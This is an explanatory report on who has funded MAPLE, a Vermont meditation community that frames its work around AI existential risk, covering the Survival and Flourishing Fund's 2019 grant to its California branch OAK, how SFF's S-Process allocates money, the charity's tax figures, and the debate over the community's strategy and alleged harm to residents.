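# Who has funded MAPLE: the Survival and Flourishing Fund grant and other support

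## MAPLE, its charity and how the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides

The Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE) is a residential meditation community in Lowell, in northern Vermont. Its founder and head teacher is Soryu Forall, a Vermonter who trained in monasteries in Japan, India and China. MAPLE presents its work as a response to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects), especially from artificial intelligence. Its income comes from donations, grants and guests' payments. In late 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which directs donations to groups concerned with humanity's long-term survival, recommended $100,000 for OAK, MAPLE's sister project in California. This section explains which legal entity was behind OAK and how SFF turned its evaluators' opinions into dollar amounts.

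MAPLE's residents get up at 5 a.m. to chant, spend a week of every month in silent retreat and do more than 2,000 hours of formal practice a year, according to *Center For Mindful Learning*, a grant page from the Frederick Lenz Foundation, which funds American Buddhism. They also run the place, including its accounting, marketing and tech support. (The page gives an address that the community had left by 2018, so the timetable may be out of date.) An undated William & Mary profile, *Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE)*, lists nine residents and ten "villagers" besides Forall. It describes three ways to stay: a training residency with no fixed fee, a coworking residency for people with their own jobs and projects, and an AI residency, at $1,500 to $2,500 a month, for people who want to build AI systems that benefit humanity. The teaching draws most on Rinzai Zen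 and the Buddhism of the Indian reformer B. R. Ambedkar, though MAPLE does not fully call itself Buddhist. The Monastic Academy's *Becoming a MAPLE Steward* tells applicants that residents also practise Circling, a form of structured group conversation, and the Bio-Emotive Framework, a method for processing emotions.

By July 2021, MAPLE was describing its work in terms of existential risk. That month the charity behind it signed its 2020 tax return, whose contents appear in Siviq's *Center for Mindful Learning Inc*, an online record of American charities' filings. Under the heading "Impact on existential risks", the charity wrote that it was reducing the chance that technology would destroy life on Earth. It said that its Vermont center organised protests against nuclear weapon systems in the state, its California center trained people who were doing AI safety research, and its national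 organisation worked with cryptocurrency experts to make money ethical. This work accounted for $40,067 of the $525,887 the charity spent that year, compared with $314,360 for the leadership training program. The charity's official mission mentioned only mindfulness. Siviq's record of the 2024 return shows the same mission wording, along with $6,853 for an "AI project".

The community may have talked this way earlier, in lectures or on its website. Herschel, who lived there from 2019 to 2021, writes in *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* that MAPLE is trying to "produce saints that can apprehend x-risk", but does not say when the idea arose. Seishin, a member of the community, likewise calls preserving life on Earth the larger point of the work in the Voices with Vervaeke interview *The Monastic Academy w/ Seishin*.

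### MAPLE, OAK and the Center for Mindful Learning

MAPLE's legal entity is the Center for Mindful Learning, a Vermont charity formed in 2011. *Vermont Nonprofit Navigator* (Suozzo) dates its tax exemption to September of that year. In its 2020 and 2024 returns, the charity gives "Monastic Academy" as the name it does business under, and MAPLE's training pages pair the two names in the same way. Donations to MAPLE therefore go to the Center for Mindful Learning.

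The William & Mary profile says MAPLE was founded in 2011 in one paragraph and in 2008 in another, where it describes Forall's return to Vermont. The most likely explanation is that Forall began teaching in 2008 and the charity followed in 2011. The community came to its present site later. The charity's 2015 return, filed in October 2016, gave an address in Johnson, Vermont, and its 2017 return, filed in May 2018, gave the Lowell address.

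OAK was the charity's Californian branch. The best evidence is a $15,000 grant that the Lenz Foundation gave the Center for Mindful Learning in 2019 "to establish a new, modern monastery, OAK, in the San Francisco Bay Area". The money was to help the branch meet its operating costs and find longer-term donors. In its return for 2020, the charity reported that it had local chapters, branches or affiliates and no related organisation, as one would expect if OAK were part of the charity. The William & Mary profile places MAPLE and OAK in a network called CEDAR (the Community for the Experience and Development of Awakening and Responsibility), along with a third community, Willow, in Canada. MAPLE was the network's first member.

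SFF and the Lenz Foundation probably mean the same project by "OAK", though this is an inference. Both paid the same charity for a project of that name in the same year, but only SFF spells the name out, as "Optimizing Awakening and Kindness".

The charity, the Vermont monastery and OAK all existed in some form when SFF held its round in the last quarter of 2019. The charity was eight years old, and ProPublica's *Center For Mindful Learning Inc* has its financial returns for every year from 2012 to 2023. The monastery was well established. OAK was new, with expenses to cover and a donor base still to build. It is unclear whether it was already training AI safety researchers when it applied to SFF, because the charity's statement about that work is in its return for the following year.

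### Where SFF's money came from

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, organises people to evaluate them and publishes recommendations to help donors decide where to give. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher in Berkeley, set it up with the support of Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer and philanthropist who co-founded Skype. Its first funding was a grant of about $2 million in 2019 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Critch had also co-founded. Tallinn's donations had funded that grant. SFF also has its own donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the holder recommends gifts, at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. SFF expects its main 2026 round to distribute $63.64 million.

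In 2019 SFF could pay only charities, so an applicant had to be a charity, belong to one, or find one willing to take the money on its behalf. SFF's grant table therefore has a "receiving charity" column, which often gives a name other than the grantee's. Money for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Money for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters went to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, which also received the grant for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. A receiving charity can be the grantee's parent or just pass the money on, and the table does not distinguish the two. The Lenz Foundation's grant shows that OAK's receiving charity was its parent.

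### The S-Process in 2019

In SFF's S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", Recommenders evaluate the applications and Funders supply the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) names five of the six Recommenders in the round that produced the OAK grant: Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Critch, Eric Rogstad and Oliver Habryka. The sixth stayed anonymous. The two Funders were Tallinn personally and SFF from its own account, so both Funders' money came originally from Tallinn.

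Each Recommender first assigned every applicant a marginal value function (SFF writes "marginal utility function"), which describes how much good each further dollar would do. The curve normally slopes downwards. For example, a Recommender might think that the first $20,000 would keep a project running, that the next $50,000 would pay for a useful assistant, and that anything beyond $150,000 would go unspent. In the software SFF used by 2021, Recommenders drew the curve by setting the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would do no good, and how sharply the line between them bent.

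Each Funder then specified, in the same way, how valuable it would be to let a given Recommender direct one more dollar. These curves determined how much weight each Recommender got. In the second round of 2021, the Recommender with the most influence directed about twice as much money as the one with the least.

A spreadsheet combined the two sets of curves and simulated what would happen if the Funders delegated various amounts to various Recommenders. SFF's 2019 announcement does not give the exact rule. In the 2021 version, the simulated Recommenders took turns, each allocating $1,000 to the applicant that the actual Recommender valued most at the margin, until the money ran out. The Funders could then adjust the results by hand. They could also make other gifts based on what they had learned. SFF warned that some of the listed grants might fall through for practical reasons.

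A hypothetical example shows how this affects a project that divides opinion. Suppose two Recommenders, Anna and Ben, each have $100,000 of influence and are considering two projects. Anna values the first at 10 points per dollar, up to $80,000, while Ben values it at zero. Both value the second at 6 points per dollar, up to the full $200,000. Anna's simulated money goes to the first project until it has $80,000, and her remaining $20,000 goes to the second, along with all of Ben's. The first project therefore receives $80,000, even though Ben thinks it is worthless, and the second receives $120,000.

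Under a majority vote, the first project would get nothing, because one vote out of two is not a majority. It would also get nothing if the Recommenders averaged their scores, since its average of 5 is below the other project's 6. In the S-Process, Ben's zero only keeps Ben's own share from the project. The project still gets the money from Anna's share unless Ben changes Anna's mind, or the Funders reduce Anna's weight or intervene at the end. This would be true even if four more Recommenders agreed with Ben, as long as Anna still had $100,000 to direct.

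SFF intended this. Its 2019 announcement said that the system generally favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and that the list did not represent the group's average opinion. There is a reasonable case for the design, because a committee that needs broad agreement will tend to pass over strange projects, including the few that would have turned out very well. But the design gives little protection against one person's mistake, a problem SFF had partly addressed by 2024. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves are the equal-weighted average of everyone else's. In the example, that participant would have sent its money to the second project.

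A single Recommender could have accounted for the whole OAK grant. The grants listed under SFF's own account in that round total $920,000, so an even split among six Recommenders would have given each about $153,000 to direct, which is more than OAK received. But SFF did not publish the weights or the individual curves, so it is equally possible that several Recommenders liked the project.

### The veto, and the time Recommenders had

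In the 2019 round, any Recommender could also veto the group's public endorsement of a grant without anyone else's agreement. A Funder could still make the grant, but it would not appear on the list of the round's recommendations. SFF promised to eventually list all of its own grants on its website, without describing the vetoed ones as S-Process grants.

OAK is on the list, so none of the six Recommenders vetoed it, but that is weaker evidence of approval than it may seem. A Recommender who thought the project a waste of money could easily have let it pass, because a veto publicly snubbed the applicant, mildly snubbed a colleague, and might not have saved any money. The Recommenders of the second 2021 round worried that outsiders would read an unused veto as personal approval, and they agreed unanimously to give up the power.

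In that 2021 round, six Recommenders handled $9.6 million, which went to seventeen organisations according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant table. They had three long meetings and an optional fourth, and did the rest of the work on their own, around other commitments. Only some applicants were properly investigated, usually by one person over a few hours. For the rest, Recommenders relied on existing impressions or on the word of people they trusted. One Recommender concluded that a number of six- and seven-figure grants were based on remarkably little.

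The 2019 round was much smaller, with about $2 million in listed grants from both Funders, and there is no comparable public account of the hours Recommenders spent. But they were volunteers working with a spreadsheet that SFF was still developing, and they probably did not have much more time for each application. A low score is therefore hard to interpret, because the simulation treats an application that a Recommender studied and rejected the same as one the Recommender never got to.

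## The 2019 grant and MAPLE's other income

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) public record of the OAK grant is a single table row in its announcement for the last quarter of 2019. The row lists SFF as the source, OAK as the organisation, $100,000 as the amount, the Center for Mindful Learning as the receiving charity, and general support of OAK as the purpose. SFF gave no reasons for this grant or any other in the round. All 29 entries in the table were for general support, which an organisation can spend on anything it needs, so the stated purpose doesn't show what SFF hoped OAK would achieve.

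SFF also did not say which Recommender wanted the grant, so any of the six, including the anonymous one, could have been OAK's supporter. SFF allowed each of them to publish their own scores, provided they protected the privacy of the anonymous Recommender and the applicants, so one of them could still clarify this.

SFF's announcement also leaves out Recommenders' connections to applicants. For example, it does not mention that Critch had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that teaches reasoning skills and received $200,000 in the round. The lack of any disclosed connection to OAK is therefore no evidence about whether any Recommender had ties to MAPLE.

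### The size of the grant

OAK's $100,000 was about 11% of the $920,000 that SFF recommended from its own account, and 5% of the $2.01 million from both Funders. From SFF's account, only the Longevity Research Institute ($160,000) and the Center for Applied Rationality ($150,000) received more, while Ought, a non-profit that built AI tools for reasoning, received the same amount. Counting both Funders' money, OAK tied with AI Impacts for eighth place among 20 grantees. It received more than some long-established groups, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge ($70,000) and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute ($30,000).

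Jaan Tallinn's list of 15 grants in the round did not include OAK. This is only weak evidence that he disliked the project, because SFF's account also held money from him, and four other groups on SFF's list were also missing from his. The two Funders set their weights separately, so OAK's supporters may have had more influence over SFF's account than over Tallinn's. The Funders may also have divided up the grants for convenience at the end. But Tallinn funded the other four groups (the Charter Cities Institute, the Earth Law Center, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Modeling Cooperation) in later rounds, and SFF's lists show no later grant from him to OAK.

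### Whether the money arrived

SFF warned at the time that some of the grants it recommended might fall through. The best sign that OAK's did not is that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the "total funding distributed" for the round at $2.01 million. This is exactly the sum of the 29 recommended grants, and it would have been $1.91 million without OAK's. SFF also seems to use "distributed" deliberately, since it usually writes "expected to be distributed" for its more recent rounds.

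Still, according to the same entry, SFF had finalised "most" of its decisions, so someone may have added up the table before all the payments had gone out. The charity's tax returns cannot resolve this, because the public figures give total gifts without donors' names. The tax return of the foundation that sent the money would be a better source. SFF labels the grant's source "SFF DAF", meaning its donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. American charities must itemise grants of more than $5,000 to other domestic organisations, so a payment to the Center for Mindful Learning should appear in that foundation's return for 2019 or 2020, unless SFF used another account.

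If the payment went through, it very likely came out of SFF's start-up grant of roughly $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. That grant was large enough to cover the $1.8 million that SFF recommended from its own account in the last two quarters of 2019.

### SFF's other rounds

SFF's combined list of recommendations runs from the third quarter of 2019 to the main round of 2026. Only OAK's 2019 row lists MAPLE, OAK or the Center for Mindful Learning as grantee or receiving charity.

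| Round | Total ($ million) | Grants to MAPLE, OAK or the charity |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | 0.88 | None |
| 2019, fourth quarter | 2.01 | $100,000 to OAK |
| 2020, first half | 1.82 | None |
| 2020, second half | 3.63 | None |
| 2021, first half | 9.76 | None |
| 2021, second half | 9.61 | None |
| 2022, first half | 8.06 | None |
| 2022, second half | 10 | None |
| 2023, first half | 21 | None |
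| 2023, second half | 21.29 | None |
| 2024, main round | 19.86 | None |
| 2024, AI hardware round | 4.1 | None |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | 16.61 | None |
| 2025 | 34.92 | None |
| 2026, main round | 63.64 | None |

The totals are SFF's own, except those for the third quarter of 2019 and the Initiative Committee, which are sums of the individual grants. Part of the money for 2025 and 2026 depends on recipients raising matching donations.

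OAK's absence after 2019 is unusual for a grantee from its round. Of the 20 groups that SFF or Tallinn supported in that quarter, 17 appear in later rounds, counting the writer Jason Crawford and his project, The Roots of Progress, as one grantee. The exceptions are OAK, the Longevity Research Institute and a community centre in Berkeley for rationalists and effective altruists.

A complete change of evaluators does not explain it, at least at first. Habryka and Rogstad were Recommenders again in the second half of 2020, along with four people who stayed anonymous, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). SFF also kept making grants that only a few Recommenders favoured. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) divides each grant among three panels of Recommenders and a simulated average of all of them.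 The whole $100,000 for the Plurality Institute came from one panel of three people, and none came from the other two panels or the simulated average.

SFF also continued to support some work on the mind. In the first half of 2020 it recommended $30,000 from Tallinn for Milan Griffes to take a degree in mental health at Johns Hopkins University, and in the first half of 2023 it recommended $379,000 for the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies. Neither grant was for a monastery, but they suggest that SFF did not automatically rule out projects far from AI research.

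The simplest explanation may be that OAK or MAPLE never applied again. SFF publishes only the names of successful applicants, so an organization missing from its lists may have been rejected or may not have applied.

The Initiative Committee is a partial exception, because it does not take applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* explains that Tallinn, Critch and Rogstad discuss possible grants with a few anonymous voters, and that the committee approaches groups itself. It made 28 grants in 2024. None went to MAPLE, and MAPLE's failure to apply cannot be the reason. But the committee chose a small number of projects from everything its members knew about, so the lack of a grant is only slight evidence that they considered MAPLE and decided against it.

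The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the groups that SFF would have supported with another $5 million or $15 million, according to a simulation. The Center for Mindful Learning is not among the receiving charities, but the list includes only recommendations of at least $100,000 or at least a tenth of what the applicant had asked for.

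MAPLE could also have received money that these lists do not cover. The combined list omits all 15 of Tallinn's personal grants from the last quarter of 2019, which appear only in the original announcement. The gap is larger for the second half of 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total of $21.29 million for that round included $9.62 million recommended by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme. The grants in the combined list add up to only about $11.2 million, so most or all of the Lightspeed money must be missing.

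Speculation Grants, which SFF makes before a round has finished, are another possible gap. In 2025 SFF showed them only beside organisations it went on to recommend, so an applicant that received one but was not recommended might not appear. Tallinn and the other Funders can also give privately. The combined list does not yet include results from the three themed rounds SFF announced for 2026.

### The Lenz Foundation

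The other known grant for OAK was $15,000 from the Frederick Lenz Foundation, a funder with quite different aims from SFF's. It was less than a sixth of what SFF recommended for OAK in the same year, but it was typical for the foundation. The Lenz Foundation's *Our Work* reports 587 grants totaling $9.11 million as of January 2026, an average of about $15,500.

The foundation is inspired by Frederick Lenz, an American spiritual teacher also known as Rama, and aims to strengthen Buddhist organisations in the United States. It funds meditation, women's leadership in Buddhism, joint projects between Buddhist groups, and help with fundraising and management. None of its seven funding themes mentions existential risk. A new monastery was a natural candidate for its support, regardless of its teachers' views on AI.

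### Gifts and fees in the charity's accounts

Everything the Vermont monastery and OAK received through their charity should be included in the totals on its annual tax return, Form 990. ProPublica has published the main figures for 2012 to 2023. The 2024 figures below come from a profile of the charity by Impala, a company that sells data on non-profits.

| Year | Revenue ($ thousand) | Gifts and grants | Programme fees | Spending |
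|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 208 | 183 | 25 | 208 |
| 2013 | 292 | 263 | 11 | 201 |
| 2014 | 222 | 178 | 41 | 193 |
| 2015 | 292 | 228 | 64 | 201 |
| 2016 | 280 | 205 | 75 | 203 |
| 2017 | 455 | 367 | 94 | 306 |
| 2018 | 770 | 643 | 124 | 362 |
| 2019 | 587 | 407 | 173 | 413 |
| 2020 | 1,101 | 889 | 209 | 526 |
| 2021 | 991 | 757 | 232 | 463 |
| 2022 | 993 | 823 | 167 | 600 |
| 2023 | 650 | 543 | 98 | 599 |
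| 2024 | 844 | n/a | n/a | 588 |

From 2012 to 2023 the charity took in $6.84 million. About 80% of that was gifts and grants, and 19% was programme fees. SFF's $100,000 would be about 1.5% of the total.

The grant would have mattered much more in the year it arrived. SFF made its recommendation at the end of 2019, so the charity could have recorded the money in either 2019 or 2020. It would have been 17% of revenue and a quarter of gifts in 2019, or 9% of revenue and 11% of gifts in 2020. At the 2019 rate of spending, $100,000 would have kept the charity running for nearly three months.

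The charity's growth must have come mostly from donors other than SFF. Gifts had already reached $643,000 in 2018, before SFF made any grants. They fell by $235,000 in 2019 and rose by $481,000 in 2020, and SFF's money could account for only about a fifth of that rise.

The charity as a whole took in more than it spent in every year from 2013 to 2023, and its 2019 surplus of $174,000 was larger than SFF's grant. OAK, the Californian branch, could still have needed the money, since these figures combine its finances with those of the Vermont monastery. Some of the charity's assets may also be hard to spend. In 2017 its assets rose from $288,000 to $1.58 million and its debts from $101 to $1.14 million, probably because it bought the property in Lowell with borrowed money. At the end of 2023 it still owed $1.05 million.

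Whoever lent that money also supported MAPLE, at least in a loose sense, but ProPublica's summary does not identify the lenders. According to the summary, the charity reported transactions with "interested parties" every year from 2018 to 2023. These can be loans, grants or business deals involving people such as officers and their relatives, but the summary does not specify which kind MAPLE reported.

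Programme fees are what a charity earns from its own activities. For the Center for Mindful Learning, they presumably include payments from residents and retreat guests. They peaked at $232,000 in 2021, when they could cover half of the year's spending, and had fallen to $98,000, or 16% of spending, by 2023. At the $1,500 to $2,500 a month that MAPLE has asked for its AI residency, $98,000 would pay for 39 to 65 months of one person's stay. The tax figures do not show how much residents paid or how much of the fee income came from short-term visitors.

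The charity seems to have raised its gifts cheaply. In 2017 it spent $10,002 on fundraising and received $367,286 in contributions and grants, according to Suozzo. It paid nothing to professional fundraisers from 2012 to 2023.

Impala's *Center for Mindful Learning Inc* lists the Fidelity Investments Charitable Gift Fund, the Morgan Stanley Global Impact Funding Trust and the Tan Teo Charitable Foundation among the charity's institutional donors for 2024. It puts the largest grant the charity received that year at more than $260,000, but doesn't identify the donor. That is over two and a half times SFF's grant and nearly a third of the charity's revenue for the year.

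The Fidelity and Morgan Stanley funds hold donor-advised accounts for many people, as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation does for SFF, so readers can learn little from the funds' names about who chose MAPLE or why. Such a donor could be a former resident, a Buddhist with no interest in AI, or someone who gives mainly to reduce existential risk.

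## The case for funding a monastery to reduce existential risk, and the objections

SFF gave no reason for its OAK grant beyond "general support". Someone involved may have explained the grant elsewhere, but most of the public argument about MAPLE is about whether the training works and whether it hurts people.

The closest thing to an explanation is a comment by Herschel, the former resident who wrote *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* in 2025. Writing a year later, Herschel recalled that MAPLE got sympathetic attention around 2019 from rationalists, a loose community concerned with clear thinking and the dangers of AI. Herschel had the impression that they found MAPLE's attitude reasonable, given what they already believed, and potentially important. Herschel was not discussing the grant, but people at MAPLE and SFF had acquaintances in common. Two people who had worked for the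 Center for Applied Rationality, which one of the Recommenders co-founded, have trained at MAPLE, and some participants in the center's workshops have trained there or at OAK, so a Recommender could easily have heard of OAK through friends.

Another Recommender, Oliver Habryka, has since helped fund criticism of MAPLE. In 2026 Kyle Hubbard, who trained there from 2020 to 2023, published a long letter calling MAPLE a "high-control group", a term Hubbard prefers to "cult". Hubbard thanks Habryka and three others for covering basic living expenses while the letter was being written, and says they did not guide its conclusions. Habryka's support for the letter does not show what he thought of OAK in 2019.

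Hubbard also says that most of MAPLE's income came from a handful of large donors, some of them residents, which is consistent with the one very large grant it received in 2024. Two or three times a year, residents and newly arrived apprentices also had to call people they knew and ask for money. One of them got a donation from a grandmother. Herschel's post on the rationalist forum LessWrong and the comments under it discuss only MAPLE itself, so they bear on the grant indirectly.

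### MAPLE's argument

In *The Case for MAPLE*, Trinley Goldenberg (2026) answered Hubbard with a long defence of the community. Goldenberg, a resident for more than five years and a former Head of Operations, argues that existential risk persists because of a fundamental bias in the human mind, which people working on the problem have neglected. In Goldenberg's view, rationalist training can't correct this bias on its own, but spiritual attainment in a monastic tradition can. Goldenberg concludes that the world needs a new monastery for the problems of this age, including AI, and that MAPLE is doing a great job as one. After so long at MAPLE, Goldenberg has reasons to think well of it, but was about to leave and expected the post to hurt future job prospects.

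Herschel explains the same strategy with more emphasis on competition, and argues that the incentives around AI lead towards disaster even though nobody wants it, so escaping them will take very unusual virtue and skill. In Herschel's account, monasteries have a record of producing people with unusual virtue, but existing ones are too conservative and premodern to take on AI.

A former AI fellow at MAPLE described how a few such people could affect everyone else. The fellow understood MAPLE to be designing a "trustworthy religion" to offer later to "cyborgs", meaning people who work so closely with AI that it almost becomes part of their minds. The fellow expected these people to become more powerful as AI improves, but also more isolated and confused, and to want a new way to decide what matters. If they adopted a compassionate religion, they might use their power well. The fellow was describing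 a future in which AI gradually takes over human decisions, since a sudden leap in its abilities would leave no time for this.

A monk who trains at MAPLE for part of each year wrote in 2026 that the whole AI problem is religious and that MAPLE is making a new religion to guide AI. Another member described the project more modestly on LessWrong, saying that MAPLE exists to help answer what is good and to help people describe the answer in mathematics that could guide a machine. This member claimed a big advantage over nearly all of Western philosophy, but called the chances of success "slim and dim".

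The argument therefore depends on three claims:

- The danger from AI comes partly from the motives of the people building it and from the race between them.
- Monastic training can change people's motives for the better.
- A few exceptionally trustworthy people, or a religion they shape, can influence those who build AI or work closely with it.

The argument for OAK in 2019 may have been much simpler. If OAK was going to house and train AI safety researchers, as its parent charity later said it did, a funder needed only to believe that the training would improve their work. That would have been a fairly ordinary reason for a grant, and it would not have depended on claims about saints or a new religion. According to Hubbard, Soryu Forall narrowed MAPLE's mission to AI only in the spring of 2023, when he announced the goal of a superintelligent AI that would "turn the world into a monastery",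 so SFF's Recommenders could not have been judging that plan in 2019.

### What MAPLE does about AI

MAPLE's most concrete AI program is its AI residency. *Monastic Academy*, an entry in a directory of similar communities, describes the residency as coaching and mentorship in the careful development of AI. The former fellow mentions talking to students about why they thought cultivating the mind was the key, but not any research that came out of the stay.

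The mathematician Joshua Meyers (2026) gives a clearer example of how the training might help a researcher. Meyers wants to develop an alternative basis for science and technology that would support a healthy biosphere, and warns that a mistake could produce something worse than the present one. Meyers entered monastic training to become fit for that work, and in June 2026 was gathering people for a three-month program. Making a researcher more careful is a more plausible effect of the training than converting an industry, but Meyers was giving a reason for entering and had no results to report.

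Forall proposes an "Artificial Wisdom" system that would balance and direct other AI. He discusses it in the podcast *THE SOUL OF A.I. #1 "Cyborgregores & Artificial Wisdom" w/ Soryu Forall*, together with the "cyborgregore", a collective mind involving AI systems. The word combines "cyborg" with "egregore", an occult term for a group mind. Hubbard says that Forall claimed to have read this mind in deep meditation and found that it was suffering. Goldenberg objected that "cyborgregore" is just a useful, non-mystical name for something that needs one. Hubbard then changed "semi-supernatural deity" to "semi-supernatural entity", but maintained that contact through meditation was a mystical claim. If Hubbard has reported the claim accurately, it does seem mystical, and a funder would have no obvious way to check it.

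This seems to be a small part of what MAPLE does. The charity's "AI project" accounted for about 1% of its spending in 2024, although that figure may leave out staff time and housing costs. Herschel thought that, apart from one AI researcher, people at MAPLE did not understand AI well enough to do anything useful about it in research or politics.

### Would it work?

Herschel accepts much of MAPLE's diagnosis, including the claim that people in modern culture have forgotten what joy and love are for. But if competition drives the AI race, changing a few people's motives may not slow it, because a company can replace an executive who refuses to compete, and rivals can overtake a company that slows down.

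The history of moral movements is not very encouraging either. People at MAPLE like to cite the Quakers' influence on the abolition of slavery. Herschel doubts this example and suspects that economic incentives did more than cultural progress for abolition, feminism and civil rights. Herschel also thinks most religious revivals of the past two centuries gave their members a few decades of fervour and little else.

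Herschel argued that monastic training can improve people, citing as evidence that humans seem to have invented monasticism at least three times and that monasteries have produced a small but fairly steady number of people whose virtue is obvious even to foreigners. One critic replied that people have invented oppressive institutions hundreds of times, so an institution can spread without being good for its members. The critic also suspected that we admire monks because religion has shaped our idea of virtue.

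There is better evidence that MAPLE changes people in some way. Even Hubbard credits it with freeing residents from addictions, strengthening their characters and making them less anxious. He calls going there "the best decision I ever made" and leaving the second best. The monk who visits each year says that Forall's lessons, which began with a remark that a mop was too dry, have led to kinder and more skilful action. Still, someone can become calmer and more disciplined without becoming a better judge of what to do about AI. Herschel saw few "micro-saints" at MAPLE, and found its advanced students too lopsided to be trusted with training a larger group.

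A Zen practitioner in the same discussion raised a doubt about Forall's credentials. Zen teachers normally receive "dharma transmission", their own teacher's formal recognition that they can carry on the lineage. As far as this person knew, Forall had some permission to teach but had not received transmission, so students had to judge him on his own merits. Herschel thought this hardly mattered, and said Forall's permission came from Shinzen Young, a well-known American meditation teacher. According to Hubbard, Young later asked Forall to talk less about societal collapse and to stop giving trainees demanding intellectual jobs. Hubbard says Forall responded by attacking Young's integrity in front of the community, and the formal connection between them ended. If Hubbard's account is right, MAPLE lost one of the few outsiders with the standing to correct its teacher.

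The link between training and influence seems weakest. One commenter wrote that "you don't save the world by doing inward-looking stuff at a monastery." The commenter argued that schools for becoming inspiring rarely produce inspiring people, and that MAPLE's graduates would lack the fame, power or skill to matter. Herschel replied that many religious leaders did train in established institutions, as musicians do, but had no strong answer to the objection about graduates' fame, power or skill. Herschel could think of three things MAPLE might hope for. Its people might solve the technical problem of making AI safe, which Herschel called "mostly just silly". They might spread their wisdom through the technology industry, which Herschel considered more plausible but still unlikely. Or they might fix the incentives behind the AI race "somehow".

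The former fellow answered that influence would come from the religion, whether or not its designers were famous. Religions have changed how huge numbers of people cooperate. But most new religions stay small, and MAPLE would need to find its converts among a particular group of powerful people before humans lost control of AI. The fellow recognised that some of the claims behind the project needed testing, and hoped that someone would design experiments that could prove them wrong.

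MAPLE tries to recruit people who already have some influence. On its application page, the Monastic Academy asks for natural leaders who have achieved a lot and feel an urgent need to act on existential risk. However, a former director of admissions says most people go to MAPLE because they have nowhere else to go, or because they see in Forall an authority they lack.

Annie Lowrey (2023), in *États-Unis. Le moine qui attend un "dieu de l'IA"*, a French reprint of an article from The Atlantic, portrayed Forall as a monk who wanted to create an "enlightened AI". The summary added that many experts listened to him and attended retreats at the monastery. By November 2026, he had also drawn attention in Greece, where LiFO's *Μια σέχτα στην Αμερική θέλει να σώσει την ανθρωπότητα από το AI* (2026) said that he hoped to "conquer" Silicon Valley. A retreat may change an expert's priorities, but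 to show that MAPLE has reduced the risk from AI, its supporters would need an example of an attendee who then made a different decision about building it.

The training may also deprive residents of the connections they would need. Creative Good's *The cult* (2026), summarising a New Yorker profile by Sam Kriss, describes Forall as telling followers to cut off all contact with the outside world. In Hubbard's milder account, some residents kept up a few outside friendships, but most had much less contact than before, and Hubbard sometimes went months without speaking to anyone outside.

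### Harm to residents

Herschel estimates that MAPLE traumatises nearly all its members "at least a little bit", and some more seriously, but also thinks that most arrive already traumatised and leave in about the same state or slightly better. Herschel says that sleep deprivation, intensive indoctrination and heavy social pressure are standard in monasteries, and that MAPLE is fairly careful to get people's informed consent. But Herschel later compared the training to a start-up or competitive bodybuilding, where the most common outcome is burnout and some psychological damage, and admitted that MAPLE does not tell applicants this. Without that information, their consent is not very well informed.

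MAPLE's former director of admissions, whom another participant quoted in the discussion, is grateful for the training and says MAPLE can be transformative for the right person, someone with a fairly secure sense of attachment to others and, ideally, friends and mentors elsewhere. MAPLE's screening has never been good enough to find such people, and the former director accepts part of the blame. Retreat centres in the Goenka tradition reportedly screen applicants far more thoroughly, though they are much less intense. The former director usually advises people not to go to MAPLE and thinks "Stay Away" is probably good advice for most.

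Hubbard's allegations are more serious. Hubbard knows of five residents who seem to have had some sort of psychosis during or after their training, two of whom went to hospital involuntarily. Another five had suicidal thoughts, and one of them survived a suicide attempt within a year of leaving. Hubbard divides the five cases of psychosis by about 35 residents to get a rate of 14%, compared with a lifetime rate of about 3% for American adults.

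That 14% is probably too high. Thirty-five seems to be roughly the number living at MAPLE at its peak, but people came and went over the five years in which the cases occurred, so more than 35 people were at risk. If there were 100, the rate would be 5%. MAPLE may also attract people who were already vulnerable. On the other hand, Hubbard thinks there were more cases, and comparing a few years of someone's life with a lifetime rate favours MAPLE. Hubbard is not a clinician and admits that others would dispute some of the cases. Even so, two involuntary hospitalisations in a community of this size should worry a funder.

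Herschel, who defends MAPLE from some of its critics, said Hubbard's factual claims broadly seemed true but disagreed with some of the tone and implications. Goldenberg calls the harsh criticisms of MAPLE "spurious or confused". Answering earlier allegations, MAPLE said it expected people "to take personal agency for their mental and emotional well-being". A former apprentice replied that this was unreasonable when neither MAPLE's answers nor its website listed the specific risks of the training.

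Much of the disagreement is about how much harm the goal could justify. Herschel argues that people should accept more harm when the stakes are very high, just as they accept that special forces soldiers end up traumatised. Hubbard says Forall once asked a room of residents what proportion of traumatised students would be acceptable, suggesting 20%, 50% and 100%. One commenter called this kind of reasoning "Pascal's abuser", after Pascal's wager, because someone does obvious harm and excuses it with a microscopic chance of saving the world. The commenter linked it to Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, which describes how the rationalists' founding essays seemed to promise readers a place in a small elite shaping humanity's future.

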